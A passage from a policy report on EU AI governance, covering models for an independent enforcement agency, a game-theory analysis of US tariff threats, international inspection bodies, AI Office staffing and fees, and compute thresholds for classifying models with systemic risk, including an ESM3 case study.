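| Whom it supervises directly | Credit rating agencies and trade repositories, which record derivatives trades | 40 complex financial groups that operate across borders | Significant banks in the euro area |
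| Who decides | A board made up of the heads of national regulators | An executive board with a chair and five independent full-time members | A supervisory board drafts decisions, and the European Central Bank's Governing Council adopts them |
| Who appoints the chair | The board of national regulators puts forward the chair, and the European Parliament must approve | The Commission proposes candidates, Parliament reviews them and the Council appoints | The central bank proposes, Parliament approves and the Council appoints |

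ESMA separates investigation from judgment by having an independent investigating officer examine the company before the board decides on any breach or fine. But the board members run national authorities, so they may want to protect companies from their own countries. AMLA reduces this problem by giving decisions on fines to full-time members who don't run a national authority. At both agencies, the chair has a fixed term and can lose the job only for serious misconduct or an inability to do it. Both agencies also collect fees from the companies they supervise, which makes it harder to pressure the agencies through their budgets.

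The Single Supervisory Mechanism puts the largest banks under the supervision of the European Central Bank. Joint teams of its staff and national supervisors do the daily work. CERRE thinks this model gives banks more equal treatment, but notes that national supervisory cultures still differ and that the system needs to be transparent enough to remain accountable.

The banking model is the hardest to copy for AI. The EU treaties guarantee the central bank's independence, and one article allows governments to give it tasks in bank supervision. No equivalent article exists for AI. The Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) is the closest template because the EU created it through ordinary legislation, but it isn't fully operational yet, and nobody knows how well it would resist a government that threatened tariffs.

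### The reform proposals

Bruegel's March 2026 brief recommends an independent agency for the Digital Services Act but not yet for the AI Act. The Digital Services Act attracts the strongest political pressure because it touches on free speech. In July 2025, the staff of a US congressional committee published a report calling it a foreign censorship threat, and in January 2026 Poland's president vetoed the national law implementing it. Bruegel also expects the duties under the Digital Services Act to stay fairly stable, so the Commission would lose less by giving up its enforcement experts.

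The AI Act has changed a great deal since the Commission proposed it in April 2021. The original proposal had no rules on general-purpose models; the Council and Parliament added them after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Commission proposed further changes in November 2025, before the Act was fully in force. Bruegel concludes that, for now, the Commission needs its AI expertise too much to transfer it elsewhere, but that enforcement could move once the law is more stable.

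This was a change from September 2025, when Bruegel argued for a single European Digital Authority and said the danger of political interference outweighed any drawback of taking digital enforcement powers away from the Commission.

Zenner and Koomen, writing in September 2026, want the AI Act included. Zenner works for a member of the European Parliament, and Koomen is an independent analyst. They propose three steps:

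1. In 2027, the EU would set up a forum where its digital regulators share information and write joint guidance. The Commission would chair it without a vote. The forum could not issue binding decisions.
2. During the EU's next long-term budget, from 2028 to 2034, the EU would turn an existing body, the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, into a Digital Enforcement Agency. It would enforce the AI Act and the main platform laws, and step in on some cross-border data cases if national enforcement had failed.
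3. In the long term, member states would change the EU treaties to give independent agencies a firmer legal basis. This requires unanimity.

In the second step, the Commission would still decide which models carry systemic risk. The new agency would investigate their developers and impose fines through a board modelled on AMLA's. To avoid political appointments, nobody who held a political mandate or a senior Commission post could become chair.

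The existing agency provides offices, staff and administrative systems, and Zenner and Koomen hope that converting it will meet less resistance than creating a new one. They write in their summary that the plan needs no standalone legislative proposal. But they also explain that executive agencies can only manage EU programmes and cannot enforce the law against companies. The conversion would therefore need a founding act and amendments to each digital law, which makes it politically close to creating a new agency.

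CERRE's plan goes further in that its European Digital Agency could take over all the direct enforcement powers that the Commission holds under the digital laws, while reformed national regulators kept supervising smaller firms. Member states would appoint a small executive board, subject to confirmation by the European Parliament, and the heads of national regulators would sit on a second board in a personal capacity. CERRE would create the agency by merging two existing networks of national regulators, for telecoms and online services. Apple and Microsoft are members of CERRE and supported or contributed to this work, as Zenner and Koomen also point out. Companies facing supervision have an obvious interest in how the supervisor works, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

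de Streel and Meyers also describe a cheaper option, which is to separate enforcement staff from policy staff inside the Commission. This could protect an investigation from interference in its early stages. It would do less for the final decision, which the commissioners would still take. A more radical version would split the Commission itself into a political executive, a regulatory authority and a body that polices the single market.

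The main disagreement about AI is over timing. In reply to Bruegel, Zenner and Koomen say that the rules their proposed agency would enforce on AI developers will have applied for two years by the time it starts work. That is true, but a law can still change after it takes effect, and the July 2026 amendment changed the AI Office's own remit.

The AI Act requires the Commission to review by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and by August 2029 whether the EU needs a separate agency. If lawmakers wait for the second review and the agency then takes as long to build as the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), it will not be fully operational before 2033. As an intermediate option, the EU could prepare the founding law alongside the 2028 review and transfer investigations and fines to the agency first. The Commission could keep its drafting team and the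 decisions that involve the most discretion.

Any of these plans would meet opposition. The Commission would lose power, and national governments would have to help pay for an agency that may take years to produce results. Ireland has guarded its role as host of many US platforms, while Germany has defended the powers of its federal and state authorities. Still, ministers from 13 EU countries had a single digital regulator on their agenda in autumn 2025, so the idea has some support outside think tanks.

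### The enforcement game

Bruegel uses a simple game to argue that an independent agency would protect the EU from trade threats. The EU chooses whether to enforce its rules against an American company, and the US chooses whether to impose tariffs. The game has four quantities:

- *B* is the EU's benefit from enforcement.
- *L* is the US's loss from enforcement.
- *D_EU* is the cost of a trade war to the EU.
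- *D_US* is the cost of a trade war to the US.

Bruegel assumes that *B* is greater than *L*, and that a trade war harms the EU more than enforcement benefits it. The values used here, *B* = 3, *L* = 2, *D_EU* = 5 and *D_US* = 4, are only illustrative.

| | US imposes tariffs | US does not |
|---|---|---|
| **EU enforces** | EU: 3 − 5 = −2; US: −2 − 4 = −6 | EU: 3; US: −2 |
| **EU does not enforce** | EU: −5; US: −4 | EU: 0; US: 0 |

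**Without a committed threat,** the EU enforces, because enforcing gives it a higher payoff both without US tariffs (3 rather than 0) and with them (−2 rather than −5). The US does better without tariffs whether or not the EU enforces. The result is enforcement without a trade war, with payoffs of 3 for the EU and −2 for the US.

With a committed threat, the US binds itself to impose tariffs if and only if the EU enforces. The EU then gets −2 if it enforces and 0 if it doesn't, so it backs down. The US gets 0 instead of −2 and never has to carry out the threat.

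**An independent agency** ignores trade costs when it decides. Enforcing is worth 3 to it and not enforcing is worth 0, so it enforces. If the US is still free to choose, tariffs would lower the US result from −2 to −6 without changing the agency's decision, so the US does better by backing down. The EU gets 3 again. In its 2025 piece, Bruegel compared this to burning a bridge behind you so you can't retreat.

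The argument has a gap because its assumption about the US changes. In the second case, the US will impose tariffs even though they hurt it, but in the third it gives up because they hurt it. If the US is as committed in the third case as in the second, the agency enforces, the US retaliates and the EU ends up with −2 instead of the 0 it would have got by giving in. The agency ignores the cost of the trade war, but European exporters and consumers still pay it.

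The choice depends on the probability *p* that the US retaliates when it knows the agency won't yield. With an agency, the EU gets 3 − 5*p* on average, which beats the 0 it gets from backing down only if *p* is below 60%. In general, *p* has to be below *B* divided by *D_EU*. A single fine may be worth much less to the EU than avoiding a trade war. If the loss from a trade war were 30 instead of 5, the agency would be the better choice only if *p* were below 10%.

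The US might carry out a threat that no longer works, either to deter other countries that are considering similar rules or because tariffs might be popular with its own voters. Bruegel itself cites the tariffs the US introduced on vehicles from Canada and Mexico in 2025 as an example of self-defeating tariffs. The 2025 piece concedes that the US might still retaliate against an independent authority, but argues that it would gain nothing by doing so. Even if that is right, the retaliation would still harm the EU.

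On the other hand, giving in doesn't always prevent tariffs. If the US would impose them anyway, the EU gets −5 without enforcement and −2 with it, so it should enforce. The game also covers only one round, but a Commission that yields once may invite further threats, so the long-run payoff from backing down could be lower than the 0 in the table.

An agency would also remove only some of the Commission's power to make concessions. Under Zenner and Koomen's plan, the Commission would still decide which models carry systemic risk and propose changes to the law, so the US could demand a weaker law instead of a smaller fine. The UK's experience suggests that threats continue anyway. In January 2026, the US State Department threatened retaliation over an investigation into X by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, even though the British government does not control Ofcom's investigations.

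So the game supports a narrower conclusion than Bruegel's. An independent agency makes threats less useful, and it helps most against a government that weighs consequences and believes the agency is independent. It doesn't guarantee the EU a better outcome in any particular dispute.

### A worldwide body

An EU agency would still be a regional regulator, while the most capable models come mostly from the United States and China. In 2023, several researchers and company leaders proposed a worldwide body, often based on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material into weapons.

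*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) sets out four possible bodies. One would build scientific consensus on the risks, another would spread access to AI, and a third would bring researchers together to work on safety. The fourth, which is the closest to a regulator, would set international standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance.

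*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed certifying jurisdictions instead of companies. An international organisation would check whether a country's own regulator enforced agreed minimum standards on its AI developers. Participating countries would ban imports of products containing AI from uncertified countries, and could also restrict exports of AI chips to those countries. International aviation works partly like this, with a UN agency auditing how well each state supervises its airlines.

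Certification needs fewer international inspectors and leaves each government in charge of its own companies. Its weakness is that the penalty is a ban on a country's AI products. Most of the leading developers are in the United States, and banning American products would be a far bigger provocation than fining one company, so the costs in the enforcement game would be higher.

As of late 2026, no worldwide body can inspect an AI developer. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. Outside the EU, none legally required developers to evaluate their models. Many of the jurisdictions have bodies that test AI, but almost none of these bodies can act on their findings.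 Most of these jurisdictions therefore lack the domestic regulator that a certification scheme would have to certify.

International cooperation has produced softer arrangements, such as the network for AI measurement and evaluation. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but the convention has no inspectorate. Chatham House, a British think tank discussed by Schwab and colleagues, argues that real global coordination will be possible only after a cross-border AI crisis. Until then, private firms hold the information about what models can do, and rivalry between the great powers rules out binding commitments.

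The IAEA's history shows why inspection powers are hard to establish by treaty. States must consent to inspections, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept it only at sites they choose to offer. An AI treaty on the same terms would exempt the United States and China, where inspection would matter most.

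States can also stop cooperating after they join. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the treaty soon afterwards. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but any of the same five nuclear powers can veto a response.

AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear material in some ways. Inspectors can weigh and seal nuclear material, but a company can copy a trained model onto a few drives, and a training run may look much like other work in a data centre from the outside. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use, but they would need access to the model itself to find out what it can do. Companies treat their models as trade secrets, and governments increasingly see them as military assets.

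The EU can get around the need for consent by requiring any developer that sells in Europe to accept the AI Office's powers, wherever its headquarters are. How far this influences AI elsewhere is disputed. Schwab and colleagues report Christoph's argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the full documentation only to European customers. Against this, they cite Iradukunda (2025), who argues that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself. Because making a separate model for each market would be expensive, a signatory would probably apply those measures worldwide. Both arguments can be right, because it is easier to vary paperwork by country than a model's safety training.

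## Staffing and funding the regulator

A central AI regulator needs people who can find out what a model can do, and people who can turn those findings into decisions that hold up in court. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment notice from July, lists technical posts for people who test models and try to break their safeguards, specialists in cyberattacks or in chemical and biological threats, engineers who know AI chips, forecasters, and social scientists who can run experiments. Lawyers need at least two years' experience in EU digital, competition or product safety law, including hands-on compliance work or investigations. The Commission also wants operations staff and paralegals to manage deadlines, correspondence and evidence.

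Evaluators need computing power too. If they test a model through the developer's own interface, the developer supplies most of it but may also see what the evaluators are testing. If they run their own copy, they need many AI chips and a facility secure enough to protect the weights, which a thief could run without the developer's safeguards. The Commission is therefore also looking for specialists in protecting weights.

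### The AI Office's headcount

In June 2026, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Most of the safety unit's staff have a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

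Only about half of the office enforces the AI Act. Other staff promote research and innovation, for example in a unit for "Excellence in AI and Robotics". The compliance and safety units together had 71 people around the start of August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the safety unit at 36 people in late July, while Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a New York Times figure of about 40 from late September.

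Older figures are now history, but they show how slowly the office has grown:

- **May 2024:** The Commission announced that the office would have more than 140 staff when it started work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024).
- **December 2024:** It had around 85, of whom only about 30 worked on implementing the Act, wrote Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*. Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted more than 200 people on that work within a year.
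- **Autumn 2025:** It had more than 125 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.
- **November 2025:** It planned to hire 53 more people for centralised enforcement and a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test new systems under supervision, reported Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*.

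The autumn 2025 plan alone would have brought the office to about 160 people. In June 2026, the official figure was still "more than 140", the same number the Commission had announced for the office's first day.

The July 2026 notice offers about 40 contract posts in the two enforcement units during 2027. If the Commission fills them all and nobody leaves, those units will have about 111 people. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported an expansion of 38 people in late July, which may refer to the same posts.

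In August 2025, the last comparable date, the UK's AI Security Institute was much larger than the AI Office, with around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. It started in 2023 with £100 million, while Transformer put the AI Office's funding at €46.5 million in 2025, using figures from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. The two sums may not cover the same period. The institute has no law to enforce, so it can concentrate on studying advanced models, whereas the AI Office needs many of its people for legal and administrative work. Even so, the institute had more technical staff in August 2025 than the AI Office's whole safety unit had people a year later.

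The Commission's platform-enforcement team is a closer comparison, because it also investigates large technology companies and prepares fines. Christoph writes that when this team began enforcing the Digital Services Act, it had a larger staff and years of experience with competition cases.

### How many people would be enough

The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph reports the number but not the calculation behind it. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts later asked for 160 staff in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech article. Their letter adds support for the number but probably isn't an independent estimate.

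A simple calculation helps judge whether 160 is reasonable. Suppose the AI Office supervises 15 models with systemic risk and evaluates each twice a year, at release and after a major update. Each evaluation takes eight person-months, for example four people working for two months. An evaluator has ten working months a year after leave and training.

15 models × 2 evaluations × 8 person-months = 240 person-months, or 24 evaluators

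All of these inputs are assumptions. The table changes one at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Evaluators needed, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models supervised | 10 | 15 | 30 | 16 to 48 |
| Evaluations per model each year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 to 48 |
| Person-months per evaluation | 2 | 8 | 30 | 6 to 90 |

The time per evaluation makes the biggest difference because it varies with what the office counts as an evaluation. In a month, two people can read a developer's own test report and look for gaps. Repeating the most important tests might take the eight person-months in the middle column. Building new tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control could occupy ten people for three months.

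If half the staff were evaluators, Pour Demain's 160 would allow about 27 person-months for each of the 30 evaluations, and a 40-person safety unit would allow fewer than seven. So 160 is sensible if the office is supposed to develop its own tests, but far more than it needs if it mainly checks the developers' work. Much of the disagreement about staffing is about how far the regulator should trust companies' own results.

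The calculation also leaves out investigations, the handling of incident reports and complaints, and supervision of the AI systems that the 2026 amendment put under the office's control. A single investigation that occupied eight people for a year would use 80 person-months, a third of the total in the middle case.

### Why hiring is difficult

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring. In 2025 the AI Office advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, taxed at low rates, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn more than a million dollars a year. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector.

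The pool of candidates is also smaller because applicants must be EU citizens and there is informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the European think tank Interface said that there were very few European AI experts, and that many of them moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

Hiring is also slow, and in 2025 some applicants took other jobs while they waited. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty the following autumn. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser.

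The current recruitment still has most of these problems. Candidates had to express interest by 8 September 2026 for jobs that start in 2027, register separately in the EU's general recruitment database, and pass a multiple-choice test before the Commission could hire them. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six. That is a weak offer for someone who would have to leave a secure job and move to Brussels. The six-year limit also means the office will regularly lose people who have learned how to run a case.

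The Commission has had some success in hiring. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and the safety unit attracted staff from Google, the University of Oxford and the UK institute. But at least two people moved from the AI Office to the UK institute in 2025. The Scientific Panel provides further expertise, but its members can't replace full-time investigators. The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office.

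The UK institute can pay more than normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, also credits its freedom from much of the usual government bureaucracy. Wider nationality rules and faster hiring look the most useful of these measures for the AI Office. Higher pay would help too, but public salaries are unlikely to match what the richest labs offer. The Commission would have to vet foreign staff carefully before giving them access to models and trade secrets.

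### Who should pay

The EU pays the AI Office's staff from its general budget, which the European Parliament and the member states set every year within a long-term plan. This keeps the regulator financially independent of the companies it supervises, but its funding doesn't grow automatically when developers release more models and has to compete with the EU's other spending.

**Supervisory fees** would make model providers pay every year, whether or not they had done anything wrong. The European Central Bank charges banks for the cost of supervising them, and the Commission charges very large platforms under the Digital Services Act. The AI Act has no equivalent fee for model providers, so lawmakers would have to add one.

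Such a fee could be small. If each of Pour Demain's 160 staff cost €150,000 a year, including overheads, the total would be €24 million. Christoph calculates that 3% of Alphabet's worldwide turnover exceeds €9 billion, so €24 million would be less than 0.01% of the company's turnover.

Deciding how to divide the bill is harder. The Digital Services Act caps a platform's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. The same rule would work badly for AI, because a lab can lose a lot of money while developing some of the most capable models. A fee based on turnover, with an exemption for small developers, would avoid this problem. The method also has to be legally sound. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the platform fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out the calculation method in the wrong type of legal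 act.

A regulator funded by company fees may come to treat the companies as its customers. Lawmakers can reduce that risk by fixing the fee formula in law, so that no company can bargain over its payment.

**Cost recovery** charges only companies that break the rules. A 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council of the EU lets the AI Office reclaim the full cost of supervision and enforcement relating to non-compliance, including staff and technical resources. This power covers the AI systems under the office's control but not its separate supervision of models. The office can't recover the cost of routine monitoring or of an investigation that finds no breach, and the money arrives only after the office has done the work. The amendment doesn't specify whether the office keeps the money. If it did, it would have a financial reason to find breaches.

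Fines don't help pay for more investigators either, because those the office imposes over AI systems go into the general EU budget. This rule is sensible, because a regulator shouldn't depend on punishing companies to pay its staff.

An annual fee on the largest developers, with a guaranteed minimum from the general budget, would probably suit the AI Office best. The fee would grow with the industry, and the public money would protect the office's funding if a major developer challenged its fee in court.

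### The promise of adequate resources

The 2026 amendment to the AI Act added a paragraph to Article 64 requiring that the AI Office receive "adequate resources" to perform its duties and exercise its enforcement powers, "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure".

The promise of adequate resources gives members of the European Parliament a legal argument in budget negotiations, and gives the Commission a standard for its 2028 review of the office's resources. But the paragraph sets no headcount, sum or deadline, and doesn't define "adequate". Because it refers to the budgetary procedure, the promise can't override a decision to spend less.

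The preamble is more specific, calling on the Commission to provide enough human, financial and technical resources for the office to work within reasonable timeframes, including "a sufficient number of permanent personnel" with technical expertise. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create a separate duty. The recruitment notice from the same month offers temporary contracts instead, makes the posts depend on the 2027 budget and the next long-term plan, and reserves the right to postpone or cancel the hiring.

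### What a shortage looks like in practice

According to Uuk, The New York Times found in September 2026 that staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement of the AI Act. Their effect is hard to separate from that of other causes the newspaper cited, including fears about competitiveness and the Act's general exemption for testing before release. The exemption made it unclear whether the office could act on the Hugging Face attack, and more staff wouldn't settle that legal question.

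The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its new powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But checking the answers takes much more work than sending the requests, and a small team may have to leave some cases waiting while it deals with the most urgent one. AI Founders expects enforcement to be selective and to follow complaints rather than regular checks.

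A shortage also makes the office more dependent on developers' tests. The AI Act already requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, so some reliance is deliberate. But a developer chooses many of the tests and knows which results would delay a release. If the office can't repeat at least some of the tests, it may fail to detect misleading results, even if it notices when results are missing.

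Outside experts can fill some gaps, and the amendment allows the AI Office to appoint them when it supervises AI systems. But Christoph says the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller than the office's own staff. Many qualified people are likely to have worked for an AI company or to hope for contracts from one. Independence rules can exclude those with the clearest conflicts, but this shrinks the pool further. The office also needs enough experts of its own to choose good contractors and recognize poor work.

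## Identifying and monitoring models with systemic risk

A safety unit of about 40 people can't watch every general-purpose model closely, so the AI Act singles out the models with systemic risk. Articles 51 and 52 determine which models qualify, and Article 55 gives their providers extra duties. The voluntary Code of Practice adds the documents and deadlines that let the AI Office monitor a model over time.

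### How the Act classifies a model

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has *high-impact capabilities*, meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models so far. A model also qualifies if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

Testing capabilities takes time and the results can be disputed, so the Act also sets a threshold for training computation. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A written while the Code was still in draft, estimates that training such a model costs tens of millions of euros.

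The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity well in advance, so they usually know before training ends. The notification must include the estimated compute and the method used to estimate it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. If the provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model after finding out about it.

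A provider can use its notification to argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the Commission must reject arguments that are not sufficiently supported. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision and doesn't suspend the provider's duties in the meantime.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Commission bases this decision on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, test results, types of input and output, and number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new, objective and detailed reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

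Finally, the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. Outsiders can then notice if a powerful model is missing.

### Estimating training compute

An annex to the guidelines from the European Commission (2025) gives two ways to estimate compute. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. The architecture method needs only two facts about a typical language model:

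training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to run the model and about four more per parameter to work out the adjustments.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁵, so the Act presumes high-impact capabilities |
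| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Below 10²⁵ |
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | Far below 10²⁵ |

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would cross it if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

The smallest model in the table is an example from the guidelines, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. It also falls below a second, lower threshold, the one for general-purpose models. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

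A model's total parameter count can overstate its training compute, because some models use only part of their network for each token and only the active parameters count in the formula. A model with a trillion parameters, 40 billion of them active, would need just 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens.

A company that further trains somebody else's model may become the provider of a new model. The guidelines' usual test is whether the extra training used more than a third of the original compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. For the 400-billion-parameter model, the threshold would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Removing the safeguards from an openly released model can take a tiny fraction of that compute, so whoever does it will normally stay outside the model rules.

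### What the number misses

Compute is useful as a first filter because a developer can calculate it before the model exists and a regulator can check it with little effort. However, compute is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is.

The 10²⁵ threshold is now far below the frontier. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed US safety rule with the same threshold. He said the leading models used about 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the threshold, and warned about the cost to smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The EU's definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, so a developer whose model barely exceeds the threshold now has a plausible argument for an exemption.

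The Commission can raise the threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary law. A higher threshold would leave its staff more time for the most capable models, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous even after a rival trains a larger one. Raising the threshold makes sense if defences have improved or if tests show that the released models are safe, not merely because developers are training larger models.

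Some dangerous models may also fall below the compute threshold. Better training methods produce the same abilities with less compute, and a small model can learn from a larger model's answers. The European Commission accepts that smaller models may pose systemic risks because of their reach or their *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps.

Capability tests measure what the regulator cares about. The Act already allows classification based on them, and the Commission can add benchmarks by delegated act. But tests can show a capability only after a model has it, and the results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. A test that separates strong from weak models today may be too easy a year later. Developers also run most of the tests and have an interest in a low score.

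The number of users is easier to check. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. User counts work for risks that grow with use, such as manipulation, but not for biological attacks, which need only one capable user. They also work poorly for open models, because people can copy them without registering.

**Company-level triggers** attach duties to a developer instead of to a single model. California's SB 53 partly does this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A revenue test is easy to apply, but it can miss a well-funded lab that sells very little.

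Such triggers are attractive mainly because they could cover models that a company uses internally and never sells. In Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, Zhang Ying argues that EU law leaves a gap for these models. The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and its duties depend on placing a model on the market. Zhang notes that an Illinois law names development as a trigger, although the main disclosure duties in the state laws still start at deployment.

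The European Commission reads the Act more broadly. Providers must notify the Commission of a model that *will* cross the compute threshold, and Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, so some duties begin before release if the developer intends to sell the model. The AI Office expects to start talking to developers early in development. The preamble's exception for purely internal use doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

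Under that reading, the AI Office would still have a weak legal basis for supervising a model that a lab trains and uses only outside the EU and never plans to release, even if an accident with it could harm people in Europe. A company-level trigger would close more of this gap than a lower compute threshold, which would only cover more of the models that developers do release.

### A biology model outside the definition

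ESM3 is a family of AI models that design proteins. The user supplies part of a protein's sequence, shape or function, and the model fills in the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the AI Act covers ESM3.

They divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. These ratings are subjective and based on the model's documentation, not on experiments. Peppin and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

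Even if ESM3 is dangerous, it can count as a model with systemic risk under the Act only if it is a *general-purpose* model. This means it must show "significant generality", competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and fit into many products. ESM3 clearly meets the last condition, but the Act doesn't specify whether performing many different tasks within biology is enough to meet the first two.

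The AI Act's preamble supports both answers to whether ESM3 is a general-purpose model. It treats having a billion parameters and being trained on a large amount of data as a sign of generality, and even the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters. But its typical examples are models that produce text, audio, images or video. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a language test that makes ESM3 more likely to be excluded. The guidelines also list models of weather or physical systems as examples outside the rules, as Qureshi and colleagues point out.

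Other EU material weighs against this exclusion. Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider when designating a model. In its earlier questions and answers, the Commission accepted that a model specialised in one domain could still be general enough. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, so the exclusion isn't settled.

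The compute figure from Qureshi and colleagues also needs correcting. They give 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations for the smallest ESM3 model, which anyone can download for research. With 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, the formula gives about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/165 of the reported figure. The reported figure fits the largest model, with 98 billion parameters, much better. One pass through the data would take that model 4.5 × 10²³ operations, so somewhat more than two passes would match the reported figure.

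So the downloadable version is probably below even the 10²³ threshold, and removing the language test alone wouldn't bring it into scope. The largest version is above that threshold, but users can access it only through the company's interface, which has safety filters. A compute threshold for biology models may therefore cover the version with more safeguards and miss the one with fewer.

The paper proposes four remedies:

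- The Commission could interpret "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3 under the existing Act.
- It could rewrite the guidelines to cover models that do many tasks within one field.
- Lawmakers could amend the Act so that a model with systemic risk no longer has to be general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as export controls or its planned law on biotechnology.

Qureshi and colleagues favour designation together with new guidelines. The Commission should probably change the guidelines first, since a provider could otherwise cite the existing ones in court to challenge the designation. Any new test should also consider dangerous abilities, or it would cover many harmless scientific models. None of the remedies would recover copies of the small model that people have already downloaded.

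### From legal duties to a supervisory cycle

Article 55 lists the extra duties, such as testing models and reporting serious incidents, but it doesn't specify how often providers must do these things or in what form. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice supplies many of these details.

A provider first writes a *safety framework* for all its models with systemic risk. It describes how the company will assess risks, which levels of risk it will accept, which safeguards it will add as a model becomes more capable, and who is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. The people in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A safety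 team that depends on the product team for all of these will find it hard to delay a launch.

The provider then assesses each model, running lighter tests at set points during development and a full assessment before release. The Code requires it to look for new risks and to consider four every time: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the provider estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, compares the result with the risk levels in its framework, and leaves a safety margin for what it may have missed. If the risk is too high, the provider must add safeguards or hold back the model.

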